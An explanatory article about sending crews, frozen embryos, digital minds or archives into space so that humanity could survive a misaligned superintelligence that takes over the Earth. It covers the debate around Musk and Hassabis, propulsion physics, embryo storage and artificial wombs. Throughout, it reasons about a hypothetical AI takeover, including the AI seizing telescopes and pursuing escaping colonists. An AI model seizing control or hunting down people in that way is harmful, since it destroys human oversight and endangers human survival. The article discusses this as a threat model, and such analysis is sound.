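# Launching human seeds into space to escape a misaligned superintelligence

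## The proposal and what it assumes

Launching human seeds into space is a proposal for continuing humanity if an artificial intelligence takes control of the Earth and people cannot take it back. In advance or at the last moment, people would launch a crew, frozen embryos, minds running on computers, or a record of human knowledge, so that human life or culture could continue elsewhere. The proposal applies an older argument, that a species living on one planet can die with that planet, to a danger that, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the survivors.

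### Basic concepts

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, from physics to persuasion. It is misaligned if its goals are not ones people would endorse. The definition does not require hatred. An AI with no feelings about people at all could still want the Earth's land, metals and sunlight for some purpose of its own, and people would starve as a side effect. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in a February 2023 blog post, which Fortune (2023) quoted, that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do.)

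A takeover is the point after which people can no longer stop or correct the AI. It need not look like a war, and people might not notice it at the time. It is different from extinction, which could follow at once, decades later or never. The takeover is the date that matters for planning a launch, because after it a rocket can leave only if the AI allows it or fails to prevent it.

A seed here is anything launched so that human life or culture can continue or restart elsewhere. It could be a crew of several thousand or a box of engraved plates.

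A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s, but nobody has yet built such a probe. Such probes matter because their numbers can double repeatedly. If every probe makes one copy of itself per round, a single probe becomes about a thousand after ten rounds and more than 100 billion after 37, ignoring losses and travel. That is roughly one for each star in the galaxy, on the lower estimates. A small seed could use a probe to build a home before any people were alive to live in it, and an AI could use probes to spread through the galaxy after launching very little.

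Distances within the solar system are measured in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Distances between stars are usually measured in light years. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres or 63,000 AU. The speed of light, written c, is about 300,000 kilometres a second, and nothing can travel faster through space. Speeds for imagined starships are usually given as fractions of c, so 0.1c is a tenth of the speed of light. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft so far, moves at about 17 kilometres a second, or less than 0.0001c. The travel times below are distance divided by speed, and they leave out speeding up, slowing down and the curved paths of real spacecraft.

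| Destination | Distance from Earth | At c | At 0.1c | At Voyager 1's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars at its closest | about 0.37 AU | 3 minutes | 31 minutes | 5 weeks |
| Neptune | about 30 AU | 4 hours | 42 hours | 8 years |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | 42 years | 75,000 years |

### How the idea entered public debate

The public version of the idea comes mostly from Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and has long described a settlement on Mars as an insurance policy for humanity. The best-known objection dates from 2012, when Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around the SpaceX factory. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, Musk said over lunch that he meant to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other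 dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk, who had not thought of that, was speechless, and he soon put money into DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives a different account of the same lunch in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quoting Hassabis directly. It includes no remark about machines following anyone. In this account, Musk listed world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as reasons for going to Mars, and Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute and then invested $5 million to monitor what DeepMind was doing.

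The difference matters because adding AI to the list would have given Musk one more reason to go to Mars, whereas saying that the machines could follow would have given him a reason to think that going would not help. Neither account is a transcript, and both appeared more than a decade after the lunch. A third came in June 2025 from the investor Peter Thiel, a friend of Musk's. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said that Hassabis told Musk "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", after which "Elon went quiet". Thiel added that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024 and concluded that there was nowhere to go. But Thiel was talking mainly about Mars as a political refuge from the American government and "woke AI", and a month earlier Musk had told Fox News that settling Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival.

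Musk came closest to the seed plan in the spring of 2023, when he speculated to Isaacson in Austin about how long people had to build a self-sustaining colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing," Musk said. In the same conversation, he announced that he was starting an AI company to make AI safe.

SpaceX now owns that company, xAI. In its share prospectus, SpaceX (2026) dates the acquisition to 2 February 2026 and calls the business its "AI segment", which includes the Grok models. By July, xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. So the firm with the most advanced plans for moving people off the Earth is also trying to build the most capable AI it can, and it plans to put much of that AI in space. It expects to begin launching satellites that carry AI computers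 as early as 2028, and says there could be millions of them.

Three days after the acquisition, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put an updated version of the Hassabis objection to Musk. He asked why a rogue AI would not come along to Mars, since Grok will be on the ship by the time SpaceX sends people there. "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about," Musk answered. He said the important thing was that consciousness and intelligence continue, and that most of the intelligence would be artificial anyway. Patel asked whether SpaceX would have done its job if something happened to the humans but the AIs on Mars continued. Musk said yes, but added that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He does not expect people to control machines vastly more intelligent than they are. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026), he estimated that human control would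 end in about ten years.

This changes what the plan is meant to save without answering the objection. An AI that follows people to Mars is not a failure if the aim is for some intelligence to survive, and may even count as a success. But the objection, which may have come from Hassabis, remains unanswered if the plan is meant to help humanity survive an AI that would destroy it.

SpaceX's official case for leaving the Earth relies on dangers other than AI. Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus* quotes a passage from the company's filing that promises "species-level redundancy" and argues from the geological and astronomical record of extinctions, citing the dinosaurs. The reasoning is sound for asteroids, because an asteroid that hits the Earth would not also threaten a colony on Mars. Applying it to AI requires further argument, because a misaligned superintelligence might pursue the colonists.

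In December 2026 Musk again named AI among the dangers, this time in support of a more modest scheme. He proposed in an interview with Tablet magazine to store human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Mironov, 2026), a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, lists the threats Musk had in mind as natural disaster, world war and loss of control over AI.

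Beyond remarks like these, very little writing addresses the plan directly. The record consists largely of interview answers, anecdotes about one lunch and a company's sales document, and none of it contains a worked design for a seed that has to survive a hostile superintelligence. No established field studies the question, so anyone judging the plan has to draw on cosmology, spacecraft engineering, models of races between interstellar travellers, the debate over space settlement as insurance, and arguments about what a misaligned AI would want. Researchers produced most of that work for other purposes, and it fits this one imperfectly.

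### Three versions of the plan

"Sending a seed" can mean at least three quite different projects.

The most familiar version is a settlement in the solar system, on Mars, on the Moon or in a habitat built in open space. It is the only version with a company and a budget behind it. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX has tied part of Musk's pay to a permanent Mars colony of at least one million people. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* also quotes Musk on "a self-growing city on the Moon", but finds the company's filing to investors much more cautious. A settlement could receive supplies and newcomers from Earth for as long as things went well there, so it would be by far the easiest place to keep people alive. But its closeness to Earth also makes it a poor refuge from an AI. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so an AI on Earth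 could attack the settlement's computers long before it sent any hardware. It might not need to send any. Musk told Patel that he would like factories on the Moon to build AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher to throw them into deep space, one after another, at two and a half kilometres a second. If that happened, settlers would live near the AI's machinery from the start.

A ship to another star would gain distance from a superintelligence, but it could not be resupplied or rescued. Once it is a light year out, news of its position takes a year to reach Earth, and anything sent after it starts a light year behind. Nobody knows how to build such a ship. At Voyager 1's speed, it would need 75,000 years to reach the nearest star, which is many times longer than people have kept written records. At 0.1c the trip takes about four decades, but that is almost 1,800 times Voyager's speed,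 and the ship must also slow down on arrival. It then has to support life in a place that no one has visited. People might not manage to design such a ship without help from very capable AI, so they might have to rely on the kind of system they are trying to escape.

The remaining version is a silent archive, a durable record that sits somewhere remote and transmits nothing, perhaps with frozen cells or genetic sequences. It could be small and cheap because it needs no running engine or crew. Musk's December proposal is of this type, but *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (InternetUA, 2026) points out that he has not explained what would hold the information, how it would last, or how later generations would retrieve it. According to that account, he worries about a new dark age like the one he thinks followed the fall of Rome, when western Europeans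 lost the skill of building aqueducts. An archive suits that worry well because there would still be people to retrieve it after a dark age. If an AI killed everyone, only the AI or some other intelligence could read the archive, unless it travelled with machinery that could raise new people. Without that machinery, the archive would preserve something of humanity, but it is doubtful whether this counts as keeping humanity alive.

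### What has to go right

For a seed to carry humanity past a hostile takeover, five things have to be true of it.

- **It leaves in time.** People must design it, pay for it and launch it before the takeover, and how long that gives them depends on disputed forecasts of when such an AI will arrive.
- **Nothing overtakes it.** The seed has a head start, meaning the time between its own launch and the launch of whatever pursues it. A seed that travels at 0.1c with a head start of ten years is one light year away when the pursuer sets out, and a faster pursuer will close that gap eventually. Being overtaken does not have to mean an attack. An AI that reached the destination first and used up the raw material there would do just as well.
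- **The AI does not find it, or leaves it alone.** A launch is hard to conceal, and an AI that takes over the Earth also takes over the Earth's telescopes, tracking data and files.
- **It does not carry the danger with it.** A ship that needs advanced AI to fly it, or to raise children from embryos, may have the original problem on board, and settlers who escape cleanly may build the same kind of AI again a century later. The philosopher Toby Ord accordingly counts AI among the risks that planets would share.
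- **It can live where it stops.** A seed that escapes everything and then dies of a failed water recycler has bought nothing.

The plan works only if all five conditions hold, so its chance of success is the product of the chance of each condition, given that the ones above it hold. If each chance were 80 percent, for illustration, the plan would work about one time in three. At 50 percent each, it would work about 3 times in 100. Launching more seeds would help against accidents such as a broken pump or a collision with dust, because those strike ships separately. It would help much less against pursuit, since an AI that can catch one seed can probably catch the others.

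The conditions also conflict with each other. A faster ship is harder to overtake, but waiting for one raises the risk of missing the date. A powerful engine shortens the trip but gives off a lot of heat and light, which makes the ship easier to detect. Leaving AI off the ship removes one danger but makes it harder for the passengers to survive on arrival.

If the AI has no interest in destroying the seed, speed and secrecy matter far less, and the seed needs only a place the AI does not want. But an AI that restrained might also spare people on Earth, who would then not have needed the seed. The plan is most useful against an AI that would wipe out the people in its way on Earth but either could not catch a small ship that had already left or would not think it worth chasing.

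## Choosing what to send: crews, embryos, digital minds or archives

A ship's minimum size depends on what it carries. A thousand people with everything they need might weigh 100,000 tonnes, while an archive can weigh 100 grams.

Weight matters more on a trip to another star than on a trip to Mars, because a starship arrives so much faster and has to stop. A laser near the Sun could push the ship up to speed, but the fuel for braking has to travel with it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, use this equation for the braking rocket:

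Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the ship must lose, u is the effective speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass when braking starts and m₁ is the mass that arrives. For a fusion engine, which nobody has built, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 0.084c. A ship travelling at 0.1c must then start braking with 3.3 tonnes for every tonne it delivers (a calculation from their figures), and one travelling at 0.5c with about 670 tonnes. Only a light payload can therefore travel fast in a ship of reasonable size. A magnetic sail, which would brake against the galaxy's magnetic field, could save most of that fuel, but they left it out of their design to keep the assumptions conservative.

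### Crews

Sending living adults avoids most of the untested biology. Adults can repair machines, bear children and teach them. But they need food, air and room for the whole voyage, so they are by far the heaviest payload. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) puts the minimum at around 100 tonnes per person carried to another star. Most of that is habitat and life support.

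The total then depends on how many people a new population needs, and estimates vary by a factor of several hundred. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated that a ship would need 10,000 to 40,000 colonists to keep enough genetic diversity, according to the astrobiologist David Warmflash in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship “Egg”*. At 100 tonnes per person, that comes to between one and four million tonnes. In 2018, the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and the physicist Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri and arrived at only 98 people. Their travellers follow strict rules about who may have children with whom, and when, while Smith wanted a population large enough to survive an epidemic or other disaster with its diversity intact. Smith's assumption looks more prudent for a seed that nobody can resupply, but it may be impossible to launch that many people.

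Making such a ship pleasant to live in makes it far heavier than Hein's figure. Project Hyperion, introduced in Centauri Dreams' *How Will Humans Fly to the Stars?* (2012), studies whether crewed interstellar flight is feasible with current or near-future technology. In 2025 it held a design competition for a ship that could keep about 1,000 people alive for 250 years. The winning entry, Chrysalis, is 58 kilometres long, has room for up to 2,400 people and would weigh about 2.4 billion tonnes, or a million tonnes per person when full. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a much smaller ship with a number of couples, life support, databases and a factory, which they think would weigh thousands of tonnes. They dismiss it as impractical because of its weight and the social problems on board.

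Even at 0.1c, anyone who left as a young adult would be in their sixties on arrival at the nearest star. The ship must carry children or put its passengers into hibernation, which doctors cannot yet do for years at a time. Warmflash describes a compromise in which about 100 adults, mostly young women, hibernate through the trip alongside many thousands of frozen embryos or eggs and sperm. After landing, the women would bear children from the frozen stock over several years, and their daughters would do the same, so that the first generations could avoid inbreeding. At Hein's figure of 100 tonnes per person, the ship would deliver about 10,000 tonnes, or perhaps less if hibernating passengers need less room. This plan would provide the genetic diversity of a large population with a small crew, without artificial wombs or robot parents.

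### Embryos

The more radical option is to send frozen embryos without any adults. In *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012) note that people usually want a starship to arrive within a scientist's career. That requires high speed, which causes most of the engineering problems: enormous vehicles, dangerous collisions with dust, and difficulty stopping. They argue that a ship meant for survival can travel slowly. They think near-term solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight, could be enough to launch the embryos once artificial wombs work. This argument suits escape from a dying planet better than escape from a pursuer, which could catch a slow ship more easily.

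Each embryo is little more than a tenth of a millimetre across, so 10,000 of them would weigh well under a gram without their containers (a rough estimate). But every step from frozen embryo to adult needs equipment, most of which does not exist.

Of the steps needed to send embryos, freezing works best. Newsday (2025) reported that a boy was born in Ohio in July 2025 from an embryo stored for 11,148 days, about 30 and a half years. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives 31 years and 56 days, apparently because it counts up to the birth. The previous record was 10,905 days, according to FOX 13 News' *Ohio couple welcomes baby boy from 30-year-old frozen embryo*. ABC News' *After tragedy, a couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo frozen* (2026) still cited the Ohio birth in September 2026, when a Greek woman gave birth from an embryo frozen for 22 years.

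The record may understate how long frozen embryos can last, because it reflects when clinics started freezing them and not when embryos spoil. Embryos from the 1990s are also a poor guide to current methods. Progress Educational Trust's *Baby born from embryo frozen for 30 years* notes that many agencies refuse them because clinics often froze them by older methods, which are thought to leave fewer survivors after thawing. The newer method, vitrification, replaces the water in cells with a kind of antifreeze and cools them so fast that ice crystals do not form. About 95 percent of eggs survive it, according to Centauri Dreams' 2008 account of Canadian research. Nobody has tested either method for the 42 years that a ship needs to reach Proxima Centauri at 0.1c, let alone for thousands of years.

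Cold storage also depends on refrigeration equipment and its power supply. Next Nature's *Humans could recolonize Earth after mass extinctions with ectogenesis* estimates that these would limit the storage of embryos in a deep bunker to perhaps a century. A spacecraft far from the Sun could use the surrounding cold instead, but it would face a different problem.

That problem is radiation. Cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, break DNA. Living cells repair much of this damage, but frozen cells cannot, so it builds up until they are thawed. Crowl, Hunt and Hein raise this as a limit on frozen adults, but it applies to frozen embryos too.

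On the way to Mars in 2011 and 2012, an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.48 milligrays of radiation a day inside the spacecraft (a gray is a unit of absorbed radiation). At that rate, embryos would receive about 7 grays on a 42-year voyage and about 175 on a 1,000-year voyage. The true doses would be higher, because the Sun's magnetic field keeps some cosmic rays out of the solar system. Four or five grays at once kill about half of untreated adults, but the comparison is loose, since an embryo has no bone marrow to destroy and freezing prevents some of the chemical damage that radiation causes. Still, designers of a voyage lasting millennia would have to account for doses in the hundreds of grays. Packing more embryos would help only if some fraction of them survived intact.

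Experiments in orbit are encouraging but fall well short of this. *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (Edwards, 2021), a review of embryo-based survival plans, cites a 2017 study by Wakayama and colleagues in which freeze-dried mouse sperm produced healthy offspring after nine months on the International Space Station. The same group later obtained healthy offspring from sperm stored there for nearly six years, and estimated that such sperm might last about 200 years on the station. In 2021 it sent up frozen two-cell mouse embryos. Astronauts thawed and grew them for four days, and some reached the stage at which an embryo would normally implant in the womb. No mouse has been born from those embryos. The station also orbits inside the Earth's magnetic field, which deflects much of the radiation that a starship would encounter.

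The obvious remedy is shielding. The librarian and researcher Matthew Edwards argues in *Space ectogenesis* (2021) that embryos are much easier to shield than astronauts because they are so small. Their shield would be far lighter than a crew's, but still heavy. Five metres of water, which provides about half as much matter per square metre as the Earth's atmosphere, would weigh about 590 tonnes around a container 40 centimetres across and about 173,000 tonnes around a spherical crew habitat 100 metres across.

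So a well-shielded freezer is a few hundred times lighter than a well-shielded crew, but still too heavy for any solar sail in prospect. For sunlight merely to balance the Sun's pull on 590 tonnes, the sail would need an area of almost 400 square kilometres, even if it weighed nothing. The Japanese sail IKAROS, which flew in 2010, measured about 200 square metres. A faster ship could manage with less shielding, but it would need the powerful engine that Crowl, Hunt and Hein hoped to avoid. (All the radiation totals and shield weights here are rough estimates, not published designs.)

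### Artificial wombs and the first children

After the voyage, a machine would have to grow each embryo into a baby. Edwards's review found no system capable of complete ectogenesis, the development of an early embryo to birth entirely outside the womb. Researchers have worked on the early and late stages of pregnancy separately, for medical reasons.

doc.surf's *Embryo space colonization* reports that researchers have cultured human embryos for at most 13 days, just inside the 14-day limit that many countries set. Implantation, when the embryo attaches to the womb, has been hard to observe. In June 2026 TechNews reported that a Stanford team had built a three-dimensional model of the womb lining and watched human embryos implant in it. The model is a tool for studying infertility and does not carry a pregnancy forward.

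Artificial wombs are also being developed for very premature babies. Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* describes the best known, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which kept eight lambs in fluid-filled bags in a 2017 experiment. By 2023 the hospital had tried it on more than 300 lambs and wanted to begin human trials, eventually treating babies born as early as 22 weeks, according to Freethink's *Artificial wombs for preemies move closer to human trials*. That September the FDA (2023), the US medical device regulator, asked its advisers how a first human study should work. It was considering the devices only for extremely premature infants.

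Two other groups reported on their progress in July 2026. A Barcelona team kept premature sheep alive for up to 21 days, and regularly for 14, and one sheep, Gaia, was living normally more than a year later. Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026) reports that the team thinks 10 to 14 days is enough for regulators to allow a human study, and that the next phase, bringing the device into clinical practice, would cost seven to eight million euros and take about two years. But the Australian researcher Matt Kemp, whose device uses the fetus's own heart as its pump, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that clinical use was at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). Kemp hopes to give babies another three or four weeks of growth.

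These devices all connect to the umbilical cord of a fetus that has already spent months in its mother, and none starts from an embryo. The Philadelphia team has said that its device was neither intended nor able to replace a whole pregnancy. Doctors count pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilisation, so a baby born at 22 weeks has been growing for 20. That leaves a gap of about 18 weeks, from day 13 to week 20, which is nearly half of normal development and includes the formation of the organs and placenta. A seedship would need a machine that could cover this gap for every child, with no doctor within light years.

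The babies would then need parents. Crowl, Hunt and Hein proposed androids with bodies for physical contact and expert software that can hold a conversation. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, doubt that this is enough, because nobody fully understands what other people contribute to a child's development and so nobody can specify a replacement. The contribution may even be biological, since babies seem to pick up many of the microbes they rely on from the people around them.

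Hein and Baxter discuss two views on how children would fare without adults. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language in the 1970s, which suggests that some parts of culture can emerge without being taught. But the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that an isolated group of infants would develop pathologically and die out. Android parents would presumably do better than none, but the Nicaraguan case is weak evidence for relying on them, because those children had hearing families and a school.

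Edwards is more optimistic. He imagines the children in a farm-like setting with animals, android guardians and a group of siblings, and he would bring in other species first to check that they stayed healthy. If children fell ill, the machines would delay further births until they found the cause. He also says the missions would already have been thoroughly tested on Earth, which is the weakest part of his case. Warmflash points out that a real test would mean raising babies in isolation with only machines for company, and that no present society would allow it. Testing separate parts, such as a robot that helps human parents, would be acceptable but would not show whether the whole arrangement works. The first full trial might therefore be the mission itself, which raises further ethical questions.

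Szocik, the philosopher Edwards was replying to, thinks humanity survives only if some living people carry on from those before them, as witnesses who can tell the story. He says children raised by machines long after everyone else had died would be more like a new species. Edwards, who sees survival as biological, answers that other animals manage without parents, and that a break of one generation matters less than the thriving generations that might follow. Someone who agrees with Szocik has a reason to send adults, even if that makes the payload much heavier.

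### Digital minds

A digital mind would be a copy of a human brain running on a computer. It would need no food, air or womb, and it could be switched off for the voyage. But it depends on the largest scientific assumption of any payload here. Edwards wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence anyone could upload the essence of a human mind. In October 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not record everything a working copy would need.

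If people could digitize a mind, storing it would be the easy part. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes would describe the connections in one brain. The densest storage they can reasonably imagine is a diamond in which carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms represent ones and zeros. It would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. By their figures, one gram could hold roughly all the world's data, on an estimate that is now long out of date, and a copy of everyone in Britain. DNA is less dense, at about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, but when Armstrong and Sandberg wrote, researchers had already stored 5.27 megabits in it at two thirds of that density.

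At those densities, storing the minds of eight billion people would take about 130 grams of diamond or 7 kilograms of DNA. These figures don't include spare copies, which a long voyage would require because cosmic rays damage stored data as well as embryos. A machine can correct errors in the data by comparing several copies, which it can't do for a frozen embryo.

Running a mind is much harder than storing it. Hein estimated how much a probe would weigh if it had to arrive with a working computer as powerful as a human brain, which he took to mean 10²⁰ operations a second. He projected computing trends to about 2050.

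| Part of the probe | Basis of Hein's estimate | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram | 40 tonnes |
| Solar cells | 1 kilowatt per kilogram | 100 tonnes |
| Radiators to shed heat | 1 kilowatt per kilogram | 100 tonnes |
| Everything else | half the computer's mass | 20 tonnes |
| Total | | 260 tonnes |

The solar cells and radiators weigh more than the computer because Hein assumes that the computer needs 100 megawatts, while the brain it imitates runs on about 25 watts. A probe in space can lose heat only by radiating it, so a computer that uses this much power needs large, heavy radiators. The probe would also have to settle close to its new star to collect enough light.

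By this estimate, one digital mind weighs as much as two or three people with all their life support. Hein calls the advantage of computers over passengers a hypothesis, and expects computers to become the better option within this century if efficiency keeps improving. His own estimates of the power needed range from one megawatt to 100 gigawatts, which would put the total mass between about 60 and 200,000 tonnes. A single machine could also run a thousand minds at a thousandth of normal speed, with no extra weight beyond storage. That might be tolerable for people who had just travelled for decades switched off, but they would be slow to respond to an emergency.

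### Machines that build the rest

A probe can get below these weights by carrying no working computer, only a small factory that builds one from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg call this factory a replicator, the part of a self-replicating probe that survives the journey and copies itself. They set the upper limit for its mass at 500 tonnes, based on a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, who assumed fairly conservative technology and a fusion-powered ship. Freitas's replicator would take 500 years to make one copy.

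Their preferred figure is 30 grams, based on a comparison with living things. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, which makes more acorns, using air, water, soil and sunlight. A machine landing on an asteroid would have a harder time, so they allow it 30 times the mass for an artificial intelligence, arms and tools. The comparison shows that no law of physics rules out a self-copying object this small, but it provides no design, and an oak depends on soil and air that other organisms shaped over billions of years. They accept that nobody knows how to build the very smallest machines and use those only as a lower bound.

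Whether the replicator weighs 30 grams or 500 tonnes, a factor of more than 16 million, determines almost everything about an uncrewed seed. A ship carrying digital minds could fit in a pocket, excluding its engine and fuel, if the replicator weighs 30 grams, but would be heavier than Hein's probe if it weighs 500 tonnes. Edwards rejects digital minds partly because he thinks they would not last long enough in digital form to launch missions of their own. He may be right if they have no replicator, but a working one would answer his objection because it could copy the minds onto new hardware.

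Embryo ships could use the same approach. Hein and Baxter suggest sending genetic data instead of embryos and printing the DNA on arrival, perhaps to reprogram stem cells carried on the ship. That would remove most of the radiation problem and let many genomes fit in almost no space. A machine that turns digital data into DNA already exists, but the first version wasted 99.999 percent of its material, and printing DNA is still a long way from making a living embryo.

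### Archives

An archive is the easiest of these to send. In 2018 the futurist Alexey Turchin and the engineer David Denkenberger proposed storing information about humanity, along with samples of human DNA, under the surface of the Moon. If people died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, reach the Moon and use the archive to reconstruct humans and their culture. They thought the data would need to last about 100 million years. They suggested marking the site with a large geometric figure of small craters or trenches so that it would be noticed. They also wanted to include an explanation of how humanity was destroyed, so that the finders could avoid the same fate. The archive could be sent cheaply, they noted, as extra cargo on landers already going to the Moon.

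Archives are the cheapest kind of seed, and landers have already carried small ones to the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, put its first Lunar Library on the Israeli lander Beresheet. Its 25 thin nickel discs weighed about 100 grams in all and held 30 million pages of text and images, some of them engraved so that a reader would need only a microscope. Beresheet crashed in April 2019, but the foundation believes that the discs probably survived. A later library was lost in January 2024, when the Peregrine lander failed to reach the Moon and burned up in the Earth's atmosphere. The next month, the lander Odysseus carried another archive to the lunar surface and tipped over on landing.

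Turchin and Denkenberger rely on finders to bring people back. The finders must be able to read an unknown language, understand genetics and build some form of artificial womb, and they must want to revive an extinct species. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote for disasters in general, and their marker is poorly suited to hiding from a hostile AI, because the AI could notice any sign large enough for a future civilisation to find, and could do so millions of years earlier.

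### Lighter payloads, heavier demands

The masses below are for what arrives, excluding braking fuel. The crew figures use Hein's 100 tonnes per person, and the embryo figure adds his 260-tonne computer to the 590-tonne water shield.

| Payload | Mass that arrives | Main limit on the voyage | What it needs on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | about 100,000 tonnes | food, air, repairs and social order for decades or centuries | a place to live |
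| 100 adults with frozen embryos | about 10,000 tonnes | the same, unless hibernation works | a place to live, and women willing to bear the children |
| Embryos with machine caretakers | about 850 tonnes, plus wombs and building equipment | cosmic rays; about 30 years of storage demonstrated on Earth | a habitat built by machines, artificial wombs, android parents |
| Digital minds with their own computer | about 260 tonnes | damage to stored data and electronics | sunlight, and machines that can maintain the computer |
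| Digital minds with a replicator | 30 grams to 500 tonnes, plus data | damage to the replicator | raw material, and a factory that builds itself |
| Archive | about 100 grams | decay over as long as it takes someone to find it | a capable and willing finder |

Payloads further down the table are lighter mostly because machines take over jobs that people would have done. A hundred adults can look for water, improvise a repair and comfort a child, but on an embryo ship a machine must do all of this for about 20 years before the first colonist can take over. Hein and Baxter call this kind of ship a "Founder". They conclude that its AI would need to be at least as generally capable as one that could carry out original science by itself, because it must build a safe habitat in a place no one has seen before, with little room for mistakes. It is also unclear whether anyone could trust such a machine.

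The saving in weight is also smaller than the size of an embryo suggests. With Hein's computer and a thick shield, an embryo ship weighs around a twelfth as much as the ship with a hundred adults, not counting the wombs and building equipment. If that equipment weighed as much as Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the fraction would rise to about a seventh. To get this saving, the planners would have to perfect artificial wombs and machine parenting, neither of which the hundred adults need. The embryo ship becomes far lighter only with a replicator closer to 30 grams, which people may again need very capable AI to design.

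## Launching before a takeover

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the fastest spacecraft to have left the solar system. At its speed of 17 kilometres a second, it would need 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 192 kilometres a second in December 2024, more than ten times Voyager 1's speed, but it gained that speed by falling towards the Sun and loses it as it moves away. The craft that escaped the Sun's gravity were also small. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, lists each Voyager at 723 kilograms and New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, at 478 kilograms.

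In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) traced top speeds from a steam locomotive in 1804, which moved at about one metre a second, to Voyager 1. The top speed grew by 4.72 percent a year on average, doubling every 15 years. If that continued, people would reach 0.01c in about 112 years. Heller does not claim that it will, and the record since Voyager gives little reason to expect it. His curve dates Voyager's speed to 2015, but the probe had finished its last planetary flyby by the end of 1980. If the outbound record had kept doubling at the same rate since then, it would now be about 140 kilometres a second.

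### Nuclear, fusion and laser designs

In 1968 the physicist Freeman Dyson described a much faster starship, which would weigh 400,000 tonnes and explode about 300,000 hydrogen bombs behind it, one after another, to reach about 3.3% of the speed of light. It would take about 130 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. Around 50,000 tonnes of it would be structure and payload, enough for a few hundred people at Hein's figure of 100 tonnes per person. But the world's arsenals hold only about 12,000 warheads, a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and the United States stopped work on bomb-driven spacecraft in 1965.

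Nuclear engines that heat hydrogen in a reactor are closer to flight, but their exhaust leaves at only about nine kilometres a second. That is twice as fast as the exhaust of a good chemical rocket, but that gain would help hardly at all on a trip to a star, though it would help on a trip to Mars. DARPA, the American military research agency, planned to fly such an engine in 2027 but cancelled the programme, called DRACO, in 2025.

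Fusion would do far better. Project Daedalus, a 1970s design study by the British Interplanetary Society, described a ship of about 54,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, that would carry roughly 450 tonnes of instruments past Barnard's Star at 0.12c. It could not stop there, and its builders would first have had to collect helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had put in, but the equipment filled a building and nobody has turned anything like it into an engine.

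The faster an engine's exhaust, the less of the ship has to be fuel. In *Space races*, a study of rival groups settling the universe, Sandberg (2018) uses exhaust speeds of 0.04c for fission and 0.119c for fusion. The fusion figure is higher than the 0.084c in his earlier work with Armstrong. A ship that used its own engine both to reach 0.1c and to stop would have to launch with about 150 tonnes for every tonne delivered using fission, or about 5 tonnes using fusion (calculated from Sandberg's figures).

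A laser sail needs no engine on board because a distant laser pushes it. Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a promise of $100 million, aimed to use a 100-gigawatt array of lasers on the ground to push sails weighing a few grams to 20% of the speed of light. They would have passed Alpha Centauri about 20 years after launch. In 2017, Heller gave the planned launch date as about 2040. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the project had spent only a small part of the money and was on hold.

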